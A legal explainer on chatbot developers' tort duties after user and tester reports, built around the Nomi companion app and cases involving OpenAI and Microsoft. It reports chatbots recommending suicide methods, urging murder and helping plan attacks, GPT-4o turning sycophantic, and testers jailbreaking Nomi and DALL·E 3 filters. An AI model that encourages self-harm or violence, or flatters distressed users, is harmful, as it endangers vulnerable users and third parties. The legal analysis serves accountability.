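# Chatbot developers' duties after users report dangerous outputs

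## The Nomi complaint and the legal terms it calls for

Companies that run chatbots sometimes learn from outsiders that their products give dangerous answers, such as replies that encourage suicide or coach a user through an attack on someone else. They may receive a user report, which comes from a user, a relative or a victim, or a tester report, which comes from someone who probes the system on purpose. These reports often ask for a safety control, meaning any feature that blocks, interrupts or changes dangerous outputs, or restricts an account. Sometimes the company declines the request or does nothing.

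In the United States, the company's duties at that point come mostly from tort law, the rules under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wrongly caused the injury. Judges built most of that law case by case and state by state, long before chatbots existed, and legislatures have only begun to add statutes written for chatbots. Tort law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, when a court decides whether the company behaved as it should have.

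A complaint that a Minnesota podcaster sent to a small companion-app company in early 2025 helps introduce the terms of that law. The company answered in writing, which is rare. No one sued it over the complaint, for a reason unrelated to the quality of its answer.

### The ticket and the answers

Nomi is an AI companion app made by Glimpse AI. Users create a character, choose its personality traits, interests, and relationship to them, and chat with it. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, put Nomi's downloads at 120,000, compared with 51 million for Character.AI, the most popular service of this kind.

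Al Nowatzki, then 46, hosts a podcast that re-enacts his conversations with chatbots. He pushes them into absurd situations, partly, he says, to "mark off the dangerous spots". He had been chatting for five months with a Nomi girlfriend named Erin, and had steered the story into a love triangle in which a rival shot Erin dead, followed by messages from Erin in the afterlife. In late January 2025 he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the reply favoured the idea. He asked whether that meant killing himself. The next replies confirmed that it did and named methods, with more detail after he pressed a little. When he asked for encouragement, he got a plain instruction to go ahead. He never intended to kill himself, but he worried about a user who might.

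Nowatzki posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord server, an online forum for its users. A volunteer moderator removed the post because it was sensitive and suggested a support ticket instead. In the ticket, Nowatzki asked for a "hard stop" whenever suicide came up. He wrote that the company should at the very least add a message about 988, the American suicide and crisis line, to each response.

The support specialist replied that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", and added that the company also cared about the seriousness of suicide awareness. Nowatzki wrote back that these bots have no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. He said he would have expected the company to worry about lawsuits and its users' well-being. The specialist did not respond. Nowatzki could not take part in the Discord chat for a week afterwards,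 and nobody told him why.

Guo sent detailed questions to Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Glimpse AI, asking what the company had done about this conversation and earlier concerns, whether Nomi allowed its chatbots to discuss suicide, and whether it had any safety controls. Cardinell did not answer, but an unnamed representative sent an email that gave different reasoning. The representative wrote that suicide had no simple answers and that word blocks and blanket refusals to discuss sensitive topics had "severe consequences of their own", so the company preferred to keep teaching the AI to listen and to care about the user. On Nowatzki's concerns, the representative said that "malicious users" might still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts", and that the company welcomed white-hat reports, which come from people who test a system in good faith.

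These two answers are not very consistent. The support specialist appealed to a preference for leaving the chatbot's language alone, while the representative appealed to users' welfare, which is much easier to defend. But the email is an argument only against the hard stop. A crisis-line number could appear under a message without blocking any words or ending the conversation, and neither answer gives a reason for leaving it out. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that social networks and Google already show automatic messages like this.

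The specialist's answer was at least close to company policy. In an interview for Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, Cardinell said that conversations with Nomis "should be uncensored" and compared a company that imposes its moral opinions on them to one that enters a user's bedroom.

### Other reports, before and after

Nowatzki wondered whether he had simply manipulated the chatbot, and in early February he tried again with a new companion, leaving every setting at its default and dropping the ridiculous plot. He wrote about despair and suicidal thoughts. By his account, the companion recommended methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets the companion send messages while the user is away, and the next day he found two, both urging him to go through with suicide. The company did not respond when Guo asked about these messages.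 Two conversations by one man who knew what he was looking for are not enough to estimate how often this happened to other people. But the second makes manipulation a weaker explanation, because a user in real distress could have typed much the same things into a default companion.

He was not the first to raise the matter. Guo searched the Discord server and found that several users had reported their companions talking about suicide since at least 2023. One wrote in November of that year that a companion had enthusiastically joined a suicide pact, then backed away when the user pressed the point. The company's representative did not respond directly to questions about how it had handled these earlier posts. According to *Incident 1041* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Glimpse AI "reportedly" declined to add stronger controls after users raised concerns.

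Raffaele Ciriello, who studies AI companions at the University of Sydney, published a much broader set of tests in April 2025, after a member of the public sent him documentation of harmful Nomi outputs. He used the free version, with a false birth date and a throwaway email address. He created a character described as a 16-year-old girl, set it to explicit role-play and posed as a 45-year-old man. In The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025), he reports that in a session of less than 90 minutes he received sexual content involving a child, advice on kidnapping and abuse, encouragement to kill himself, help with planning a terrorist attack in Sydney, and calls for racist violence.

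Glimpse AI replied that anyone can easily jailbreak any major language model, that is, trick it into producing what its maker meant to prevent. It added that the reporter had refused its request for evidence, and it concluded that this was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". The Conversation had sent a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability. The company is partly right, because engineers will struggle to reproduce a failure from a summary and Ciriello had built a character that invited abuse. But these objections do not apply to Nowatzki's second test, and the Digital Trends reporter turned an innocent role-play violent with only about a dozen replies of "go on".

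The company also described Nomi as an adults-only app. Google's app store listed it for ages 12 and over, and Ciriello needed only a false birth date to get in.

By August, Cardinell was saying that a core update had addressed many of the "malicious attack vectors" in Ciriello's tests and that the reports were "likely outdated", according to *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025). A month later Samuel McCarthy, an Australian IT professional, posed as a 15-year-old and told a Nomi companion that he sometimes hated his father. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1212*, he recorded outputs that allegedly urged him to murder his father, gave graphic instructions, told him to film the killing and moved into sexual role-play despite the age he had given. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, had seen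 the whole transcript when he discussed it on RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025). If the recording is genuine, Nomi could still produce seriously dangerous outputs after the update.

McCarthy's test differs from Nowatzki's in who could be hurt. Nowatzki was worried about people who use Nomi. Someone in the position of McCarthy's father may never have heard of the app. Tort lawyers call such a person a third party, and the law treats third parties and users differently.

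As for the crisis-line message, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that between July and September 2025 Nomi still did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*).

### What a negligence claim needs

Nobody was physically harmed in these tests. Nowatzki was not suicidal, Ciriello was feigning guilt, and McCarthy was an adult playing a boy. The complaint therefore led to news stories rather than a lawsuit, even though the evidence of a dangerous product may look strong.

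The usual claim against a careless company is negligence. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists three elements: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Textbooks usually count four because they split the first into a duty of care and a breach of that duty, as the university text *Negligence Torts* does. The split is useful because different people decide the two parts. The judge decides whether a duty exists and what the standard of care is. The fact finder, usually a jury, then decides whether the defendant fell short of that standard, as the notes in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explain.

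A hypothetical case shows how the elements apply. In March 2025, some weeks after the ticket, a user in real despair, using the default settings, gets the same messages Nowatzki got, then attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries.

The user's lawyers would first have to persuade the judge that Glimpse AI owed its users a duty, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. This would be harder if the injured person were instead the father of a boy who had acted on messages like McCarthy's, since American courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's violence.

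The next element is breach, which means falling short of the care that the duty requires. A bad output does not prove breach. The jury would have to consider what a reasonable company would have done, given what Glimpse AI knew or should have known in March 2025. The ticket helps the plaintiff because it described the danger and proposed two precautions before anyone got hurt. A common way to judge breach, described in the Lewis & Clark Law School notes, is to weigh the burden of the omitted precaution against the probability and severity of the harm.

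The plaintiff must also prove causation, which has two parts. The first is factual cause, or whether the injury would have happened anyway. Because the claim is about a missing safeguard, the jury has to imagine the same user on the same evening with the safeguard in place. A hard stop might have kept the encouragement off the screen, while a crisis-line message would only have added a phone number beneath it. The crisis-line message is the cheaper of Nowatzki's two requests, so the company would find it harder to justify refusing, but its absence is also harder to blame for an injury. The plaintiff has to show only that the link is more likely than not, and under California's "substantial factor" test the chatbot need not be the only cause. The second part is legal cause. Courts do not hold defendants responsible for results that are too remote or too strange, and much of that argument is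 about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company would have expected harm of that kind.

The last element is harm, and the real Nowatzki's claim would fail here. Exposure to a danger that never materialises is generally not enough for damages. He did tell Guo that the exchange gave him "a weird feeling", but courts award money for distress alone only in limited circumstances, and he would be unlikely to qualify because he went looking for the danger.

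Even an injured user might recover little, because the app's terms of service limit the company's liability for AI-related harm to US$100, according to The Conversation. Courts do not always enforce such caps for physical injuries. The cap should not apply to a third party, such as a father who never signed up, because he never agreed to the terms.

### Strict liability: the product instead of the conduct

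Unlike negligence, which concerns how a company behaved, strict product liability concerns the product it sold. If a defect in the product caused an injury, the maker is liable even if it took all reasonable care. Courts developed the rule with manufactured goods in mind, reasoning that an injured customer can rarely find out what went wrong inside a factory and that the maker can better bear the cost and spread it through its prices.

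A plaintiff can also bring a negligence claim about a product, which is easy to confuse with a strict liability claim. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant designed, made or supplied the product, was negligent in doing so, and thereby caused the plaintiff harm. A strict liability claim requires proof of a defect instead of negligence. The instruction's first line includes an optional "also" ("also claims"), which suits the many plaintiffs who bring both claims.

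The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much Nowatzki's ticket matters to the hypothetical user of March 2025. The ticket is close to the centre of a negligence case, but a strict liability case does not, in principle, need it. If Nomi had a design defect, meaning a danger built into every copy by the way its makers designed it, the defect existed before Nowatzki complained. A user hurt in 2023, before anyone had complained, would have the same strict liability claim.

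The difference between strict product liability and negligence is smaller in practice. Many states expect a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, feasible version that the company could have sold instead. Deciding whether that version was worth its cost is much like deciding whether a careful company would have built it. In most states, a claim for failure to warn also depends on what the maker knew or should have known, which makes the user's support ticket relevant again.

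A strict liability claim would also have to treat the chatbot as a product. American courts have long been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products, so the company can argue that a chatbot is a service or speech. Strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. A plaintiff must still prove harm and causation, so Nowatzki could not have won under either strict liability or negligence.

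### What a ruling on the pleadings decides

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. At this point, called the pleading stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they state a claim that the law recognises. Bare conclusions, such as "the company was negligent", do not count as facts. In federal court the claim must also be plausible, not merely conceivable. Nobody testifies, and the judge does not yet consider the defendant's version of events. Newspapers often report early rulings in chatbot cases as if a court had found the company responsible, but usually the court has decided only whether the claims can proceed.

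Suppose the imaginary user's complaint alleged that Glimpse AI had refused the hard stop because it valued uncensored chat above its users' lives. If the details made that plausible, the judge would have to take it as true at this stage. The judge would not yet weigh the representative's email about the harm that word blocks do, or the claim that testers had tricked the model. Denying the motion would not settle why the company refused, or whether a hard stop would have saved anyone from injury. The case would move into discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. This would help the plaintiff, who could obtain any internal messages about Nowatzki's ticket and learn what the company did with the 2023 posts. After discovery, the company could ask for judgment again, this time on the evidence. The case would go to trial only if that request failed and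 the parties did not settle first.

A dismissal settles more than a denial does, because it means that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true. Judges often let the plaintiff rewrite the complaint and try again, however. A negligence suit by Nowatzki himself would most likely be dismissed at this stage, because his account, even if entirely true, describes no injury that a court would compensate.

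Guo describes a lawsuit against Character.AI over the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The suit alleges that a chatbot on the platform encouraged him to take his life, with a message to "come home" to it. Character.AI moved to dismiss the case under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, and argued in part that "suicide was not mentioned" in the final conversation. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, answered that people do not need to use the word for others to know what they mean.

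A judge can treat those two arguments differently. The free speech argument is mainly a question of law, and the judge may rule on it immediately or decide that it must wait for more facts. What "come home" meant in that conversation is a question of fact. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must accept any reasonable reading that favours the family, but a jury may later reject that reading. A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other cases, though they may find it persuasive.

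## How a user's or tester's report gives a company legal knowledge

For most claims, an injured user who gets past the pleading stage must prove what the company knew or should have known, and when. Lawyers call this knowledge "notice." A user report can establish notice, but only if it reached the company and described a danger like the one that caused the injury. The user's lawyers must also persuade the judge to let the jury see the report.

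### Actual and constructive notice

California's Civil Code, as reprinted in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), distinguishes actual notice, which is "express information of a fact", from constructive notice, which is "imputed by law". A support ticket saying that a chatbot recommended suicide methods gives the company actual notice of the user's report. The report may be wrong, and the company does not have to believe it, but it can no longer claim that nobody raised the issue.

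Constructive notice usually depends on something the company actually knew. Under section 19 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person who knows of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry would have revealed. Nowatzki's ticket covered only his first conversation, but if a prudent company would have tried similar messages on a default companion, as he soon did himself, Glimpse AI had constructive notice of what that test would have shown.

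A fault does not create constructive notice merely by existing for a long time. In a case against a city over a minor street defect that had existed for "several months", nobody tried to prove that the city actually knew about it. The California Supreme Court held that constructive notice ordinarily requires actual knowledge of facts that would prompt an inquiry, and that the mere existence of a minor defect is not enough. A chatbot company can make the same argument about a failure that was in its model for months before anyone complained.

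The argument is weaker for a manufacturer than for a city. American courts commonly expect manufacturers to keep up with expert knowledge in their field and to test their products. A company that never tested how its chatbot handles suicidal users could not easily excuse itself by saying it had found no problem.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Companies learn things through the people who work for them, and those people do not always pass on what they learn. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, deals with this through imputation, which treats what an agent knows as known to the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent discovers that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land and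 does not tell her. If the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the collector, she takes the land subject to that claim, as if she had known about it.

California's version, section 2332 in FindLaw's text, covers whatever an agent should pass on if acting honestly and with ordinary care. If a support specialist reads that a chatbot is urging a user towards suicide and closes the ticket, the company will struggle to defend itself by saying its engineers never heard about it, because the specialist's job was to receive such messages and ordinary care meant forwarding this one.

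Whether the law treats a company as knowing what its agent knows depends on the agent's role. In *Rhinock v. Price*, a 1933 California case, a car salesman knew that a customer still owned a Lincoln the salesman had received during a sale. The court imputed that knowledge to the dealership because the salesman had learned it while doing his job. An employee who hears about a chatbot's failure at a party, and whose work has nothing to do with the product, is a much weaker source of notice.

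Contractors can be agents too. DeMott defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, so an outsourced support worker may qualify regardless of the job title in the contract. It is less clear whether the volunteer who removed Nowatzki's post from Nomi's Discord server was an agent, which would depend on how closely Glimpse AI directed its moderators.

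In California, companies can also cite *Lucas v. Pollock* (1992), in which the Court of Appeal repeated a rule that imputed knowledge helps only people who were dealing with the agent. A user injured in March never dealt with the specialist who read someone else's complaint in January. But *Lucas* concerned a landowner, and a company that hears from its customers only through support staff has few other ways of learning about a fault. The injured user can also avoid the dispute over imputed knowledge by arguing that the company was careless to let safety reports stop at the support desk.

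### Knowing about a risk and knowing about a person

A company may know a great deal about its users as a group without knowing anything about the one who gets hurt. According to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's data show that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% is more than 1.35 million people.

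OpenAI therefore has actual notice that many of its users may be at risk. This helps a plaintiff who argues that the company should have designed and tested ChatGPT with those users in mind. It helps much less if the plaintiff argues that the company should have intervened to protect a particular person at a particular time. A report about a named user, such as the victim's report alleged in Doe v. OpenAI, is far stronger evidence for that argument because the company can respond by reviewing or suspending a single account.

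A chatbot company also stores its users' conversations, which may contain a warning even if nobody sends a report. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law and two other firms filed *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint about Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked every word" she wrote about wanting to die, and that the company never alerted a crisis provider or her family. OpenAI could answer that storing a message is different from reading it. That answer would be less convincing if an automated system had flagged the conversations, because the flag would have given the company a reason to read them. It is not settled how far a danger detected by software counts as known to the company.

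The same complaint alleges that OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that distressed users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. Plaintiffs often plead actual and constructive notice as alternatives in this way because they cannot see a company's internal messages until discovery.

### When a jury may see earlier complaints

The rule against hearsay limits how a plaintiff can use another user's complaint. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Another user's email is hearsay if the plaintiff offers it to prove that the chatbot encouraged suicide, but not if the plaintiff offers it only to prove that the company received a warning, because the email's truth does not matter for that purpose.

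A New York appeals court applied this distinction in *Smalley v Harley-Davidson Motor Co. Group LLC* (2015), holding that customer complaints about motorcycles were not hearsay because the plaintiffs were not offering them to prove that their contents were true. Manufacturers sometimes object that the distinction is artificial, since a warning about a danger is informative only if the danger is real. Jurors may find it hard to treat an email as proof that a company was warned but not as proof that its product was faulty. A judge can instruct them to use the email only for the first purpose, or exclude it if the risk of confusion is too great. To prove the fault itself, a plaintiff needs other evidence, such as the chat logs or testimony from the person who complained.

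The earlier incident must also resemble the one in the lawsuit, and how closely depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. The Arkansas Supreme Court requires a high degree of similarity when the evidence is meant to show that a product is dangerous, but relaxes the requirement when it is meant to show that the maker was aware of a potential defect. A federal trial court in Texas said in *Knauff v. Dorel Juvenile Group, Inc.* (2010) that even evidence of the maker's awareness needs "reasonable similarity". Once the plaintiff shows reasonable similarity, any remaining differences affect only how much weight the jury gives the evidence.

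Judges have admitted quite large collections of complaints as evidence of notice. Alexander Law, a plaintiffs' firm, cites Toole v. Baxter Healthcare (2000), in which a federal appeals court upheld the use of 270 complaints about breast implants to establish notice. Internal documents can also show notice. In a case that reached another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit (1999), the trial judge had admitted a redacted report by a manufacturer's product liability task force because it showed notice of earlier accidents.

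Similarity will be difficult to judge in chatbot cases, because the same model can answer two people differently and companies update their models often. The court in *Knauff* explained that the defect or product at issue determines what counts as similar. A plaintiff will therefore describe the defect broadly, perhaps as the lack of any interruption when a user mentions suicide, so that Nowatzki's ticket matches an injury on a later version of Nomi. The company will describe it narrowly, as one reply from one version with one set of user-chosen traits. The broader description seems better when the complaint concerns a missing safety control, because an update that changes the chatbot's style does not add the control. But even a broad description would not easily connect Nowatzki's ticket to a user whom Nomi helped to plan an attack on someone else.

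The same test applies when a company wants to show the jury that its product rarely causes harm. According to *Product Liability and Other Similar Incidents*, by the defence firm Rumberger, evidence that accidents did not happen must also concern the same type of product in substantially similar circumstances. Millions of harmless recipe requests would therefore show little about how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

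### Seven hundred burns in Liebeck v. McDonald's

The best-known American case in which earlier complaints were used against a company concerns McDonald's coffee. In February 1992 Stella Liebeck, aged 79, bought a cup at a McDonald's drive-through in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Cain's *The McDonald's Coffee Lawsuit* describes how she put it between her knees to take off the lid and spilled it on her lap, suffering third-degree burns that required skin grafts. She was a passenger in a parked car. The popular story that she was driving is wrong, though CUHK's class handout *The McDonald's Hot Coffee Case* repeats it.

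McDonald's had received about 700 burn complaints in the ten years before Liebeck's accident, and Cain similarly counts more than 700 claims between 1982 and 1992. Only some of these involved third-degree burns substantially similar to Liebeck's. The company had spent over $500,000 settling such claims, and its quality assurance manager, Christopher Appleton, had testified in a 1986 case that he knew of the risk and had no plans to lower the coffee's temperature. Liebeck's lawyer had also brought that earlier case, so he could show that McDonald's had received the complaints and that a responsible manager had considered the danger and decided to change nothing.

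Appleton's testimony at Liebeck's trial showed how little McDonald's had done with its own records. He believed that its insurers handled how severe each burn was, and he admitted that the company had no good measure of it. When the lawyer asked how many people would have to be burned before he would insist on consulting specialists, he said he had no number in mind.

McDonald's replied that the burns were too few to matter. Its human factors engineer called them "statistically insignificant" beside the billion cups it sold each year, and one juror responded that "each statistic is somebody badly burned". The complaint rate was tiny, at one per 24 million cups according to the handout, or closer to one per 14 million by Cain's figures.

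There is a sound legal point behind the juror's remark. A low rate of burns cannot show that McDonald's was unaware of the danger, since the company had to know about the burns to calculate the rate. The rate is relevant to whether the company breached its duty, because a reasonable company does not redesign a product after every freak accident. But it does not account for how bad the injuries are or how cheaply the company could prevent them. The judge, Robert Scott, stressed that McDonald's had made no serious effort to put a simple, adequate warning on the lid.

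The jury awarded $200,000 in compensation, reduced to $160,000 because it found Liebeck 20% at fault. It added $2.7 million in punitive damages, about two days of McDonald's coffee revenue. Scott cut the punitive award to $480,000, and the parties then settled for an undisclosed sum. The case does not bind other courts or establish that a certain number of complaints is enough. A company's knowledge of burns also does not always mean that its product is defective. In McMahon v. Bunn-O-Matic (1998), which the handout also describes, a federal appeals court rejected claims that coffee above 140 degrees Fahrenheit was defective and that the maker of a coffee machine should have warned that the machine's coffee was 180 degrees.

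A large chatbot company can make its complaints look even rarer by comparing them with its number of users. Seven hundred reports would be fewer than one for every million people who use ChatGPT each week. But many people who see a dangerous output never report it, and some of those it hurts are in no condition to do so. The number of reports also depends on how easy the company makes it to send one.

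### Messages from a user in crisis

The simplest kind of report is a message from the user. In May 2026 Paul Hebert, who founded a support group called the AI Recovery Collective, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that he is representing himself after the plaintiffs' firms he approached did not take the case. He alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically between March and August 2025, and that in May of that year it told him to lock himself in at home while he had a firearm. He also alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four written "suicide notifications" he sent between June and August.

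The messages would give OpenAI actual notice if Hebert can prove that they arrived and what they said. A failure to reply does not undo that notice, but it does not prove receipt either. Hebert says that OpenAI acknowledged a separate request, for his personal data, within 43 seconds. An acknowledgement that fast is presumably automatic, so it would show that the request arrived but not that anyone read it.

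OpenAI may not have ignored Hebert completely. The podcasters Grater and Haworth, in *When AI Chatbots Convince You You're Being Watched*, summarise an interview in which he describes a support ticket that OpenAI answered after 30 days, saying it was overwhelmed. If the ticket was one of the four notifications, which is unclear, the late reply weakens his claim that the company never responded but adds to his evidence that someone there read his report.

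The dates may be a bigger problem for him, because messages sent from June onwards cannot show what OpenAI knew in May, when the alleged lockdown took place. They could support a claim for harm he suffered after June. They might be even more useful to another user who was hurt in a similar way in the autumn of 2025, because OpenAI would have had all four messages by then.

### Testers who thought a model "felt" off

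OpenAI's own testers raised a much vaguer concern about GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could raise safety concerns about mental health. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

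Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers' remarks are weak evidence of actual notice because they mainly concerned tone and style, and OpenAI says that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The argument for constructive notice is stronger. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet its pre-release checks included no test for it. A plaintiff could argue that a prudent company with that history would have investigated when expert testers said the model seemed off. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test and the testers' comments as signs that OpenAI released the update too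 early.

OpenAI could fairly reply that it cannot spend months investigating every vague remark, since some tester probably feels uneasy about almost every new model. But trying some emotional conversations on the new model would not have taken months.

OpenAI's knowledge after the release is much clearer. From 27 April it knew that an update could make GPT-4o dangerously agreeable, and on 2 May it said so publicly. The hearsay rule does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it. The rollback is less useful to a plaintiff, because courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness. Alice Carrier died more than two months after OpenAI restored the earlier version, so the withdrawn update is unlikely to have directly caused her death. The Carrier complaint still includes the episode, and her mother's lawyers can use it to argue that OpenAI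 knew about the danger when it continued to update the model.

### An employee who told almost everyone

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, was much more specific. In December 2023 he found a way around some of the safety filters in DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image-generation model. Microsoft used the model in its own product, Copilot Designer. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. According to Fortune (2024), a manager told him that Microsoft's legal team demanded he delete the letter, and he complied.

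In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) says he then wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, met Senate staff, and published an internal post that received over 70,000 views. He also gave the committee more than 200 examples of worrying images, some of which came from innocent prompts. For example, "car accident" produced a picture of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. On the same day as the letter, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He had earlier suggested warnings and a higher age rating when Microsoft would not withdraw the product.

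Jones was doing this research on his own initiative, so what he knew in early December might not automatically have counted as Microsoft's knowledge. That changed when he told people whose job was to receive such reports. He had sent several to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, through an email address that forwarded messages to five employees and issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass such reports on to the product team. Imputation is meant for this kind of failure, so if the office should have forwarded the reports, Microsoft cannot easily deny that it had notice by showing that the office did not forward them.

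The companies dispute how serious the flaw was. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, records that Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated Jones's concern immediately and found no problem with their existing safeguards. It also records that Microsoft's incident-reporting system had closed his case as outside its remit. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but after the press coverage some users found they could no longer produce the images he had described. The FTC acknowledged his letter but has shown no public sign of acting on it. Jones still works at Microsoft, and OpenAI later thanked him for finding another flaw.

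No court has had to decide what Microsoft knew, but the written record would make it very hard for the company to deny actual notice. An injured person would still have to connect the reports to the injury. Reports about sexualised images would be little help to someone harmed by a different kind of output.

### An entry in a public database

Entry 1041 in the AI Incident Database, about Nomi, differs from these reports because nobody has to send it to the company. Outsiders can submit incidents, and editors publish them. This entry names one editor, Daniel Atherton, and cites five press reports, which appear to come from only two separate sources. One report is Guo's investigation. Another is Ciriello's article for The Conversation, which the Economic Times republished as a third. The other two appear to be news sites' summaries of Ciriello's findings.

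The wording is cautious, full of "reportedly" and "allegedly". Software assigned the risk categories. The incident is marked "Responded", but the response listed is Ciriello's own article, not a reply from Glimpse AI.

The entry would be poor evidence that Nomi produced the outputs, because it summarises press reports about other people's conversations. It would be more useful as evidence of notice. *Figures Lie and Liars Figure* (2020), an article in *For The Defense* by defence lawyers who want courts to be stricter, acknowledges that judges have admitted accident statistics from government and other third-party sources to prove a general risk and notice of it. But a volunteer-supported catalogue of press stories is less reliable than official statistics, and a judge might well treat it differently.

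The entry does not show that Glimpse AI received or read anything. A plaintiff could argue that a careful maker of companion chatbots follows public reports about its own product, and that a quick search would have found this one. This is a reasonable argument for constructive notice, but the company would cite the street-defect case and ask what it actually knew that should have made it search.

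The articles behind the AI Incident Database entry show that Glimpse AI's staff had replied to Nowatzki and to questions from both publications. Those exchanges prove actual notice, so the entry adds little to a case against Glimpse AI. It might matter more in a case against a company with a similar product that nobody had contacted. It could also help establish when a company could have found such problems. The database dates the earlier Nomi incident to January and has a second Nomi entry for McCarthy's test in September 2025. Together, the entries suggest that a search before September would have turned up related problems, although the second entry rests on a single report.

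### Companies that would rather not know

These rules can give a company a reason to avoid information. Reading complaints carefully gives the company actual notice, and investigating them creates documents that an injured person may later show to a jury, such as the task-force report in the Tenth Circuit case. A company that keeps no records leaves less evidence. DeMott finds the same incentive among employees, who may keep quiet when they think their employer would prefer not to know. She considers this one justification for imputation, because a company gains less from an employee's silence if the law treats the company as informed anyway.

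Negligence law removes much of the advantage of ignoring reports, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about. If a prudent company would have read its support tickets, leaving them unopened is no defence. Some newer statutes also require certain companies to report serious incidents.

A company could still benefit from avoiding information when a claim or penalty depends on what it actually knew. To prevent this, courts apply the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a strict test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. State courts do not have to use this test in injury cases, but it illustrates how much harder wilful blindness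 is to prove than constructive notice.

General awareness that chatbots sometimes fail would probably not meet that test. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in copyright law, where someone who gives an AI agent a broad instruction may neither know of the specific copying that follows nor be wilfully blind to it. A chatbot company could likewise say it never suspected the particular danger that hurt the plaintiff.

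Whether a company was wilfully blind depends largely on why a report went unread. If OpenAI answered Hebert a month late because its support staff were overwhelmed, it may have been careless, but it was not wilfully blind. A badly designed process could equally explain why Microsoft's reports were not forwarded. It would be different if managers had received several reports of chatbots encouraging suicide and then told staff to stop passing them on so that nobody senior would have to know.

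## What a company owes its users once it knows

A company can know about a danger without owing anyone a legal duty to act. American law has no general duty to rescue, so a person who can swim may usually walk past a stranger he sees drowning. The company's knowledge helps an injured user's case only if the company owed a duty of care, and that duty usually comes from something the company did.

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) explained for the California Supreme Court that this default duty falls on a defendant who "created a risk" of harm or made the plaintiff's position worse. The judge looks at the defendant's conduct as a whole, so it matters little whether the final mistake was an act or an omission. Under the Judicial Council of California's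 *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a person can be negligent "by acting or by failing to act".

Glimpse AI built Nomi, offered it to the public and kept it running, and the messages Nowatzki received came from that service. A company in that position cannot defend ignoring a user report by saying that it merely did nothing, just as a driver who fails to brake cannot claim to be a bystander. Ciriello also knew by April 2025 that Nomi could encourage suicide, but he owed its users no duty to fix it because he had not created the risk.

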